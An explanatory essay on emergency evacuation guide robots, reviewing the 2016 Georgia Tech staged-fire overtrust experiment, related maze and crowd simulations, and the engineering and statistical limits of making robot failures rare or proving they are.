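# Robots in dangerous situations: flawless performance or clear signals of malfunction

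## The choice between flawless performance and announced failure

Robots already do some dangerous work in place of people, such as bomb disposal, and since the early 2010s researchers have studied robots that would lead people out of burning buildings. These emergency guide robots would wait in a school or high-rise until the alarm sounded, then show people to an exit by pointing the way from a corridor junction or driving ahead of them. Their appeal is that they could react to the fire, while an exit sign points the same way even when the stairs behind it are full of smoke. Loudspeaker announcements may also rest on bad information. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review of the field, cites announcements in the World Trade Center in 2001 that told people to return to their desks.

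A robot that guides people in an emergency can also lead them away from safety. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a staged fire in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. The paper concludes that robots dealing with people in danger must either "work perfectly at all times and in all situations" or clearly signal whenever they are "malfunctioning". The Christian Science Monitor quotes this conclusion in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

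A guide robot's failure can hurt someone following it only if the robot malfunctions, nothing makes this obvious at the time, and the person keeps following. With most tools, people's own judgement offers some protection, since they notice when a drill or a lift is misbehaving and stop using it. The staged fire suggested that this protection is weak when the tool is a robot and the corridor is full of smoke. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) that people seem to believe robots "would never make mistakes". If evacuees won't doubt the robot themselves, the designer has to prevent the failure or have the robot make it obvious.

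The paper called its findings "preliminary evidence", and the caution is fair. A hidden researcher steered the robot, so the experiment tested how people react to a bad guide, not whether a robot can detect that it is guiding badly. The remedy was also still a proposal, and Georgia Tech Research Institute listed how robots might indicate the trust they deserve as a topic for later research.

### What counts as a failure

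During an evacuation, a guide robot might have to lead a dozen people from the third floor of an office block to an exit. A *fault* is a defect or a wrong internal state in the robot, such as a dead sensor or a bad map. A *failure* is the robot not doing what its task requires, which here means not getting the people to a usable exit in time.

Much of the research literature puts a third term, "error", between "fault" and "failure". In *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a dataset of medical-robot failures, a fault produces an error, such as a wrong position in the navigation system, and the error produces a failure, such as a bump into a wall. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, an overexposed camera image (the fault) causes the software to miss a glue bottle (the error), and the robot then gives its human partner an incomplete account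 of the objects it was supposed to find (the failure). The people in the corridor can't see the fault or the error, so for their purposes the word "fault" can cover both.

A robot with a fault may still do its job, for example by finding the stairs with one camera after losing the other. A robot can also fail when all its parts work. Suppose the alarm is ringing because of a gunman, so people should shelter where they are. A robot built only for fires would lead them out into the corridor with every sensor working and a correct map, and a self-test would find no fault.

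An out-of-date map is a trickier case. The wrong map is a fault, but every component works, so a check of motors and sensors would miss it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a worst case in which the robot guides people to an exit that no longer exists. This could happen if builders have closed off a staircase since the last survey.

*Helping or watching it happen* adopts a related distinction between technical failures in hardware or software and interaction failures in how the robot deals with people and its surroundings. It adds that users must often infer the cause from the robot's visible behavior. Someone following a robot through smoke will struggle to tell whether it has a broken part or is in a kind of emergency it was not designed for, and needs to stop following it either way.

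The gunman case shows that the 2016 wording is somewhat loose. The demand for perfect work "in all situations" covers it, but the duty to announce "malfunctioning", read strictly, does not, because nothing in that robot is malfunctioning. A *warning* therefore has to be defined more widely, as any signal from a robot to people that it is failing, may be failing or is outside its limits. The signal could be a red light on the casing, a spoken sentence or a message on a control room screen.

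A *silent failure* is one during which the robot behaves as if nothing were wrong. Users may not notice when a guide robot fails, so the definition in *RFM-HRI*, which requires a failure to become observable to the user, is too narrow for these robots. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes pilot studies that tested several kinds of bad guidance for a simulated-maze experiment. One robot circled an obstacle, and participants needed several loops to realise that it had failed. Another circled a large area, which could hide the failure for several minutes. A third searched everywhere except where the exit was and then started again; some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. A fourth came close to the exit and then repeatedly drove into a wall, but participants did not understand that it was colliding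 with anything.

The researchers dropped all four behaviours because people took so long to recognise them. They kept a robot that wandered and took about 90 seconds to reach the exit, compared with 30 for an efficient robot, and another that drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. The computer maze gave participants fewer clues than a real building would, and they were not exposed to smoke. Still, the pilot work shows that people can watch a robot fail without realising it, because someone unfamiliar with a building doesn't know the correct route.

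In the maze, stopping was a clear enough sign of malfunction to keep. It would be much less clear with the simplest design of guide robot, which drives to a corridor junction and directs people from there. That robot stands still when it is working, so if its software froze with one arm pointing down the wrong corridor, it would look to evacuees as if it were working normally.

*Overtrust* means relying on a robot more than is justified by its actual chance of failing or the harm a failure would cause. An evacuee might underestimate the chance of failure by assuming that the robot has live information about the fire when it has only a floor plan. Another might know that the robot often goes wrong but underestimate the harm by taking the alarm for a drill. A bad outcome does not prove overtrust. A visitor who cannot see the exit signs and follows a robot that is right 99 times in 100 has made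 a reasonable choice, even if the robot turns out to be wrong. Researchers do not all use the word in the same way, and Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues write in *Overtrusting robots* that the subject lacks conceptual clarity and a shared framework.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often the robot does its job, while safety concerns how much harm results from using it. The two often improve together, but they can differ. A robot that stops halfway through an evacuation has failed at its job, but its safety depends on how much harm the failure causes.

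The harm a robot causes by failing during an evacuation depends partly on where it stops. If it stops in a wide, lit corridor within sight of a marked exit, with a sign on its chest telling people to use the stairs, the evacuees lose a few seconds and walk out, though a robot that did this every week would be a poor one. If the same robot, no less reliable, stops in a narrow doorway, it blocks the way out. If it stops deep inside the building after leading a dozen strangers past the last exit sign they could read, it leaves them somewhere they would not have gone on their own.

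In a hypothetical comparison, Robot A fails on 10 missions in 100, each time stopping in the open and directing people to the stairs, delaying them by 20 seconds. Robot B fails on 1 mission in 100, confidently leading people to a locked door and delaying them by 10 minutes. Over 100 missions, A loses 200 seconds and B loses 600, so B causes three times the total delay despite failing a tenth as often. The difference in harm is probably larger, since losing ten minutes at once during a fire is worse than losing the same ten minutes across many evacuations.

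The first design principle in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, "Do no harm", judges harm against what would have happened without a robot. A guide robot must not direct people toward danger, block passages or exits, or slow an evacuation by drawing a curious crowd, and having no such robots is better than having ones that may add to the risk. The principle still allows a robot that often fails to help, provided that its failures leave people no worse off than if they had relied on the exit signs.

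The two options in the 2016 conclusion serve different goals. Flawless performance is a matter of reliability. Announcing a failure doesn't make a robot more reliable, since a robot that lights a red lamp has still failed to lead anyone out, but it improves safety by shortening the time that people spend following a bad guide.

### Who receives the warning

How much time a warning saves depends on who gets it and what that person can do. The people following the guide robot are *bystanders*, who never trained with it and may never have seen it before that day. Most earlier research on trust in robots had concerned *operators*, who can interrupt the machine and drive it themselves. In the maze study, Robinette and colleagues call the difference between the two perspectives significant. An evacuee cannot affect the robot and can only choose between its directions and intuition. The message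 "Localisation confidence low" may be useful to an operator, who can take over the steering, but it means nothing to an evacuee. Even a plain "I am lost" helps only an evacuee who has another way out in mind.

The evacuee is also poorly placed to take in information, because people in an emergency tend to be tense, confused and inattentive, and to react to a robot without weighing up its performance. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the research, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) found that even in calmer settings, robots were not yet designed well enough for untrained users to manage faulty or unexpected behaviour effectively.

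A *remote supervisor* watches the robot from elsewhere, perhaps a fire service control room, without driving it from moment to moment. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a scenario in which an emergency call handler takes control of a robot already inside the building and passes what its cameras show to police and firefighters. The supervisor can have training and a floor plan, and is away from the smoke. But the supervisor depends on the robot's cameras and on a network that the fire may cut. A warning in the control room also doesn't help the dozen people on the third floor until someone relays it to them or takes over the robot.

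With some designs, a warning can also come too late for evacuees to see it. When several robots guide people in turn from one junction to the next, people spend part of the journey between robots. If the robot behind them detects its mistake after they have turned the corner, they will not see its red lamp. The next robot gives some protection because it may catch the error, but an order to turn back may confuse people who are already on their way.

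### What each option can deliver

The two options in the 2016 conclusion can be combined, although its "either … or" makes them sound exclusive. A designer can fit better sensors and a warning lamp to the same robot, and the lamp will then have fewer failures to signal. There are also other options. An owner can keep the robot out of the building, as the "Do no harm" principle would sometimes require. Another approach is to change how people respond to robots. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, told a magazine that "people need to trust machines less", in remarks repeated by The Christian Science Monitor. That may work for soldiers and other operators whom an employer can train, but it offers little to a hotel guest who first meets the robot in a smoke-filled building.

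Nobody can deliver flawless performance. In *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that people often showcase robots as precise machines, yet the robots keep running into failures. Honig and Oron-Gilad found that failures are frequent in unstructured environments despite substantial effort on reliability. A burning building is a highly unstructured environment, and its layout can change even before a fire, as clutter piles up and doors close for repairs. The 2021 review recommends testing guide robots annually, like other emergency equipment, but a robot's map could become outdated in the year between tests. The review also recommends that owners deploy the robots only where they can "reasonably" guarantee that no harm will follow, which is a lower standard than flawless performance.

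Announcing every failure poses the same kind of difficulty as performing flawlessly, though it looks like a more modest requirement. A robot can announce only the failures it detects, and Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots?* pointed out as soon as the experiment became public that an indicator is tricky if the robot itself cannot tell that it is making a mistake. Taken literally, a duty to signal every malfunction clearly requires a detector that never misses one, so a smaller component must still be perfect. A dead camera is comparatively easy to detect. But the robot on its way to the walled-up staircase has working cameras and a route that agrees with its map, and it may have no grounds for warning anyone until it reaches the wall.

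## How people respond to a robot that has already failed

The 2016 experiment tested whether people become wary of a robot after seeing it fail. Being wary would help protect them when a robot cannot tell that it is making a mistake, because they then have only their own judgement to rely on.

### The staged fire

For *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 people at Georgia Tech, most of them students. The participants expected to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had told them there would be an emergency. The robot was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side.

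The main study used 26 of the 42 participants. Wagner's slides on the research, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, describe two groups of 13. The robot drove efficiently to the conference room for one group, but for the other it first led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

Once a participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant could go where the arms pointed or leave through the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs above it.

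All 26 people followed the robot. The researchers had expected people to ignore a guide that had just proved unreliable. Since nobody in either group refused, the detour had no measurable effect on whether people followed.

The team then tried three harsher conditions on the remaining 16 people. Wagner's slides list them as "broken robot" (five participants), "immobilized robot" (five) and "incorrect guidance" (six). For several of these people, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and a member of staff said it was "broken again" and gave them directions. In the incorrect guidance condition, the robot pointed during the fire to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in.

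Robinette told R&D World in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so all five exceptions were among the 16 people in the harsher conditions, and the other eleven followed. The robot directed six of those 16 to a dark room, and most of them, meaning at least four, did not leave the way they had come in. At least one of the three who left by the marked exit was therefore in one of the other two conditions.

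Groups of five or six people are too small to compare with one another, but together they suggest that the robot's behaviour during the fire mattered more than its behaviour beforehand. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Distrusting a robot does not necessarily make people safe. The two people who waited did not follow the robot's directions, but they did not walk to the marked exit either. In a real fire, they would have been standing in a smoky hallway beside a robot that was no help to them.

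### What the experiment could not settle

The closest thing to a warning in the experiment was the "broken again" announcement, which a person made before the emergency to explain why the robot had stopped on the way to a meeting. During the emergency, no robot signaled that it was failing. When the alarm sounded, participants saw a robot with its lights on and its arms moving, and they could reasonably have assumed that someone had fixed it.

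The experiment therefore supports the 2016 conclusion only indirectly. It suggests that people will not be cautious enough on their own. Robinette argued to R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted", including when people expect something that the robot cannot do. This recommendation covers more than malfunctions and is a sensible inference from the result, but the team had not tested whether people would obey a robot that told them to stop following it.

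It is also unclear how unreasonable the followers were. The hallway they had entered through was now full of smoke, and the robot was pointing them somewhere else. Avoiding smoke is a good reason to try another exit, even for someone who doesn't trust the robot. Every condition included the robot, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have gone to the back of the building unprompted. Wagner notes that evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, so the robot probably changed some people's choice. But in the main study it was directing them to an exit. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people had much less reason to go in.

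The earlier mistake was also fairly mild. It happened on an errand with no time pressure, and the robot eventually got everyone in the main study to the conference room. People could conclude that the robot was slow but knew the building, or they might think that a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" would be better at emergencies than at finding meeting rooms. These inferences are understandable but somewhat risky, since both jobs depend on knowing where things are.

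In the main study, all 13 people who had watched the robot take a bad detour still followed it. This is strong evidence that most people in this situation would follow the robot, but only weak evidence that the detour makes no difference to them, because the sample is so small. If one person in ten would refuse to follow the robot after such a detour, 13 people in a row would still follow it about a quarter of the time (0.9 to the power of 13 is 0.25). At the usual 95% level of confidence, the result rules out only refusal rates above about one in five.

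The participants were mostly students at a technical university, who may think better of robots than the average hotel guest does. Georgia Tech said education and demographics were among the things the team still wanted to study.

The researchers' own authority is a more serious problem. They had asked the participants to follow this robot, and a volunteer might assume that a university would not let its robot lead people into danger. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did or that nobody would have programmed it to lead them astray, and the second belief is close to the truth in a campus experiment.

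An experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017), which Wagner summarises, avoids part of this objection. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received security warnings. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. In interviews, 15 people said they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The experiment shows that people will comply with a robot despite their own suspicions, even when no researcher has asked them to. It did not test whether people forgive a robot for failing, because nobody had seen this one fail.

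### One failure in a computer maze

The team had some reason to expect more caution in the staged fire, because people in its computer simulations had been much less forgiving. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) gave an early account of two maze experiments, and the 2017 paper reported the full results.

The participants were online workers using their own computers. Each went through two mazes laid out like office floors and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide. They did not know that the robot would perform equally well or badly in both mazes. Their second choice therefore showed how the first maze had affected their willingness to use it.

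The two experiments differed in what was at stake. In one, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, 129 people were told to act as they would in a real emergency and, in the game, that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows the choices Robinette and colleagues recorded. The second and third rows cover only people who had accepted the robot in the first maze, since nobody else saw how it performed.

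| Share choosing the robot | Bonus maze | Emergency maze |
|---|---|---|
| First maze | 85% | 70% |
| Second maze, after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Second maze, after bad guidance | 70% | about 50% |

In the emergency maze, about half of the users stopped using the robot after it failed once. Almost everyone who had a good guide chose it again, so the drop in use was a response to the failure. Most of those who stopped using the robot said it had performed poorly.

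The bonus maze gave a less clear result. After bad guidance, 42 of 60 people chose the robot again, although only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Many were curious about what it would do. Some people also dropped a robot that had guided them well because they wanted to try the maze themselves. The rates at which people chose the good and bad robots again differed by only 13 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that a small bonus was a poor substitute for danger because people would give it up for fun.

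Asking people whether they trust a robot does not necessarily reveal whether they will follow it, which matters for studies of warnings generally. In the emergency maze, people's stated trust and their willingness to follow the robot changed together, but in the bonus maze they did not.

Whether the robot wandered or stopped in a corner made no detectable difference to how likely people were to abandon it. But the two failures had about the same consequences for the player, because by the time the wandering robot found the exit, the bonus was gone and the emergency maze had ended. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people forgive a minor mistake more readily than a serious one.

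In the bonus maze, six people who had followed a bad robot guide said they kept using it because they had not noticed anything wrong. Their continued use is therefore not evidence that they forgave its mistakes.

One weakness of the mazes, which the 2017 paper acknowledges, is that someone sitting safely at home is unlikely to feel what an evacuee feels. The mazes also simplified the decision. The game paused to offer the robot, and players had been told in advance that about half of people survived without one. Someone in a real fire would have neither the pause nor an estimate of their chances alone.

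### An earlier mistake and a crowd

A later simulation was closer to the staged fire. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) is an exploratory study of whether people are as likely to follow robots that hand them from one to the next as a robot that leads them all the way, which is called *shepherding*. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* reports the results of a virtual experiment comparing the two approaches.

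A robot guided each remote participant to a virtual meeting room, either correctly or with mistakes. An emergency began while they were busy there, and the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some also saw a crowd running to the left.

| What the participant had seen | Followed a shepherding robot | Followed robots that hand people on |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
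| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

With no crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the shepherding robot by 15 percentage points, or one follower in five. The share fell much more, by at least 33 points or roughly three followers in four, when a crowd running the other way showed people somewhere else to go. With a crowd present, so few people followed the robots that hand people on that an earlier mistake could hardly reduce the number further.

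A reputation for mistakes can hurt people even when the robot is right. If the robot is leading people to a clear exit and the other exit is jammed, those who stop following it join a dangerous crush. Wagner's slides cite the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of casualties at choke points. The 2016 conclusion is about people who trust robots too much, but in this simulation a quarter of the participants did not follow a robot that had made no mistakes, even though there was no crowd to follow instead.

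The results also depend on treating a walk through a building as one decision. Maps of people's movements in the simulation show that some headed for the robot's exit, then changed their minds and followed the crowd. A warning during the journey could therefore still reach someone who had started out following the robot. A single count of followers and refusers would not reveal this. People's accounts of what they had done also often conflicted with what they did.

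The review mentions one physical experiment by another research group, in which a robot led about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance during a simulated evacuation. That is far below 26 out of 26. The two experiments differed too much to compare directly, but the lower figure is a good reason not to treat total obedience as the normal response to a physical robot.

### When good service outweighs a bad demonstration

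Outside emergencies, people can watch a robot perform badly, say that they trust it less and then rely on it just as much. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied this with an imaginary robot that fed a cat. The 110 participants first watched a video of the robot preparing food well or badly, and read good or bad customer reviews. They then pretended to be on a 28-day safari, and each day they chose between an enjoyable jungle trip and a dull drive to another village to check that the robot had fed the cat.

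People who had seen the bad video initially rated their trust at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen the good one. After a week in which the robot worked, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. Which video people saw made no significant difference to how often they checked on the cat.

The robot then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week, and 64 of the 110 imaginary cats died. Fewer cats died among those assigned to people who had seen the bad video (52% compared with 64%), but in a study this small the difference could be chance. Average trust rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.8 after three weeks, then fell to 3.4 after the failures.

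The study suggests that merely watching a robot fail does little to protect people against overtrust. Demonstrating a guide robot's limits once at a staff induction would not make it safe. But trust built over weeks of good service cannot explain the overtrust in the staged fire, where participants had known the robot for only a few minutes and half of them had seen only poor guidance from it.

### Why the physical and virtual results differ

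Chance alone does not explain the gap between the staged fire and the simulations. If half of people abandoned a robot after one failure, as in the emergency maze, the chance of 13 people in a row following it would be 1 in 8,192. If 60% kept following it, as in the office simulation, the chance would be about 1 in 770.

It is also unlikely that people found the physical robot easier to understand. In earlier work on robot designs, the same team tested guidance signals with 196 people who saw a virtual robot, 128 who watched a real one remotely and 48 who stood near it. Wagner reports consistent results across all three groups.

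Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger makes people more inclined to overtrust. Frightened people may also be glad to share responsibility for a bad outcome with a machine. This is plausible for a real fire, but the staged fire is poor evidence for it. According to Wagner's slides, participants rated its realism low, although their scores for confusion changed noticeably. People who did not think the fire was real had little reason to be afraid. They may just have been unsure what was going on and followed the robot because nothing else in the hallway was giving directions.

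The maze results fitted the 2015 report's prediction that a robot's performance would matter more to people in an emergency than when they were playing for money. Fewer people accepted the robot when they imagined their survival was at stake, and more of them stopped using it after a failure. Felt danger may have the opposite effect from imagined danger, but showing this would take an experiment that varies the fear and keeps everything else the same.

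A robot's physical presence may be enough to make people more compliant. Robinette and colleagues point out that their maze results conflict with experiments by Bainbridge and colleagues and by Salem and colleagues, in which people carried out odd requests from robots, in Salem's case despite the robot's errors. Those experiments took place in the real world, with no fire. At the dormitory door, too, people did what a physical robot asked without an emergency.

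Georgia Tech's researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure". *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* recommends that guide robots convey authority through beacon lights and forceful gestures, because people who ignore a good guide may die. If the researchers were right, those features would also make a malfunctioning robot harder to ignore, so a robot built this way has a greater need for some way to give up its authority when it fails.

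Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the failures. In the emergency maze, players with a bad guide lost their imaginary lives at the same task they were about to repeat, and their use of the robot was then 47 percentage points lower than after good guidance. In the office simulation, as in the staged fire, the earlier mistake happened on the way to a meeting. The difference in the simulation was 15 points, or one in five of those who would otherwise have followed the robot. If a detour in the real building had put people off at the same rate, the chance of no refusals among 13 participants would have been about 1 in 18, which is low but far higher than the 1 in 8,192 implied by the emergency maze.

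The higher level of following overall in the staged fire still needs explaining, because even a faultless robot attracted only 75% of people in the office simulation. The most useful clue may be Wagner's report that participants in the fire focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. They might have doubted the robot and still followed it because they saw no other option. The crowd simulation fits this explanation, since an earlier mistake reduced following most when people could see others going another way. So do earlier studies in which operators could drive the robot themselves and typically stopped using its autonomous mode when it performed badly.

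No experiment described here separates all these explanations, and several could be true at once. The explanation about alternatives has the most direct consequence for design. If people follow a bad guide partly because they have not noticed another way out, a robot that announces its failure also needs to point one out. Otherwise they may wait beside the robot, as two people did in 2016.

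## Making failures rare and proving that they are

People may keep following a guide robot that has already led them badly, so the most direct way to protect them is to make bad guidance rare. Engineers know a good deal about how to do this, but proving that they have succeeded is harder. For a robot that works only in emergencies, the proof could take longer than the robot's service life.

### Simpler designs and narrower jobs

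If a robot needs all 20 of its components to work, and each works on 999 missions out of 1,000, the whole robot works on about 980 (0.999 to the power of 20 is 0.98). Removing ten of the components roughly halves the failure rate, even if the other ten are no more reliable than before. This favours the guide robot that stands at a corridor junction and points, because it doesn't have to drive through smoke or keep track of its position. However, it can't accompany anyone past the next corner.

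Designers also build in safety margins by making parts stronger than the expected conditions require. A guide robot might carry an hour of battery power for a ten-minute job, or electronics that tolerate more heat than people could. Margins protect against conditions somewhat worse than the designer expected, but not against problems like an out-of-date map.

Owners can also restrict where the robot works. Engineers call the permitted conditions its *operational design domain*. Companies that run *robotaxis*, or driverless taxis, rely heavily on such limits. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison of robotaxi and human crashes, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways from 2021 to 2024.

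The owner of a guide robot could similarly confine it to floors surveyed in the past month. But a guide robot starts work when conditions in the building become abnormal, so its owner can't suspend it the way a robotaxi company can suspend its service when it snows. A corridor that was within the robot's limits when the alarm sounded may be outside them two minutes later.

### Spare components and the failures they share

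When engineers can't make a component reliable enough, they often add a spare, an approach called *redundancy*. Suppose a robot has two navigation channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and each channel fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both channels fail on one mission in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

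Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Those failures disable the pair on 0.05 × 1/1,000 of missions, or one in 20,000. Unrelated failures that happen to coincide add only about one in a million. The pair still fails 20 times less often than a single channel, but 50 times more often than it would if the channels failed independently.

An event that disables several supposedly independent components at once is a *common-cause failure*. The 5% is only an illustration, but even if one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the pair would fail twice as often as the independent calculation predicts.

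The two-channel calculation also assumes that the robot can tell which channel is correct. If one channel indicates left and the other indicates right, the disagreement shows only that something is wrong. Engineers therefore often use three channels and follow the majority. If each channel has a failure chance of p, the chance that at least two fail is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million when p is 1 in 1,000. The third channel does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a cause that disables all three, which still occurs once in 20,000 missions. Voting can even make evacuees less safe, because when all three channels share a mistake, their outputs match and the robot has no sign of a fault.

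Different kinds of components share fewer weaknesses. In *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, Boshouwers contrasts Waymo's cars, which combine cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), with Tesla's, which rely on cameras alone. Critics point out that sunlight can blind a camera and fog or snow can obstruct it. A second camera would usually have the same problem at the same time, while radar might not.

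A fire weakens the case for assuming that redundant components fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that assumption for physical faults in hardware if the components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from the environment. A guide robot's computers share one body, so heat reaches all of them. Smoke obscures the camera's view and scatters the lidar's laser. A fallen ceiling panel can trap the wheels that both channels steer. Radar penetrates smoke better, but a radar channel that uses the same outdated map will steer the robot toward the same walled-up staircase.

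Smoke can make two sensors more likely to fail together even when it doesn't always disable either one. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail once in 1,000 missions on average, counting drills and routine patrols. Dense smoke fills the building on 1 mission in 100, and each sensor then has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the other. Over all missions, both fail together about once in 40,000, which is 25 times as often as multiplying their average rates would suggest. On smoky missions alone, both fail once in 400. The owner bought the robot for those missions, so an average that includes drills and routine patrols is the wrong figure to use.

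### Separately written software

A spare computer doesn't protect against a software mistake if it runs the same program as the main one, because the same input will trigger the mistake in both. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the output that most of the programs produce.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, show how much this remedy depends on independence. They consider three programs that each run once a second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong at some point in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

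Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million test inputs each. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. A likely reason is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

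Testing can easily miss this. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence that the programs fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, more than 300 times too low.

### How many clean missions a proof takes

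The arithmetic that limited what we could conclude from 13 followers in the staged fire also limits what a manufacturer can conclude about a robot. If a robot's true failure rate is p per mission, its chance of completing n missions without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

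A hundred missions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 missions without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

The missions must also resemble those the robot will face. Thirty thousand patrols through clear corridors would provide little evidence of how well it performs in smoke. Real evacuations would be better evidence, but they are rare. If 10,000 buildings each had a guide robot and evacuated for a real emergency once a decade, the fleet would complete 1,000 missions a year and need 30 years without a failure to reach 30,000. The manufacturer would probably update the software many times in those years, and each update would make the earlier missions less relevant to the current robot.

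Staged drills are quicker than waiting for real fires, but a smoke machine doesn't heat the robot or bring down ceilings, and planners tend to include only the hazards they have already thought of. Drills can therefore support a claim about failures in drills, but extending it to real fires requires a separate argument that the two are similar enough.

### When testing cannot supply the proof

For the most critical systems, the test times become impractical. Butler and Finelli write that designers of life-critical computer systems have traditionally aimed for a failure chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on missions of one to ten hours. At one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they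 would still wait about 114 years.

Testing a program, fixing each fault and projecting the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli apply this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target by removing 23 faults. But each remaining fault appears less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

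In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argue that the reliability requirements for critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A program might meet such a requirement without anyone being able to know it. Littlewood describes the reliability levels that science can justify as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

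This argument is weaker against guide robots than it might seem. One failure in 10,000 ten-minute missions is about 6 in 10,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability, and their calculations don't put that target out of reach. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. The main obstacle for guide robots is the shortage of realistic emergencies in which to test them. Testing can't show that a robot will "work perfectly at all times", since no finite number of clean missions can establish a failure rate of zero.

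### Evidence other than test missions

Instead of waiting for rare failures, engineers can use *formal verification* to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. The proof doesn't show that the specification is right, so the fire robot that leads people out during a shooting could meet its specification perfectly and still endanger them.

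Proving a large navigation program correct takes a lot of work, so engineers sometimes pair it with a much simpler program that they can realistically get exactly right. The simple program might do nothing except stop the robot when the air ahead is too hot. Suppose that navigation leads people towards dangerous heat once in 1,000 missions, and that the simple program has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault. The chance that bad navigation coincides with a faulty check is then about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is easier to justify here than with two complex programs, because a fault-free program can't have faults in common with another. The calculation leaves out failures of the heat sensor.

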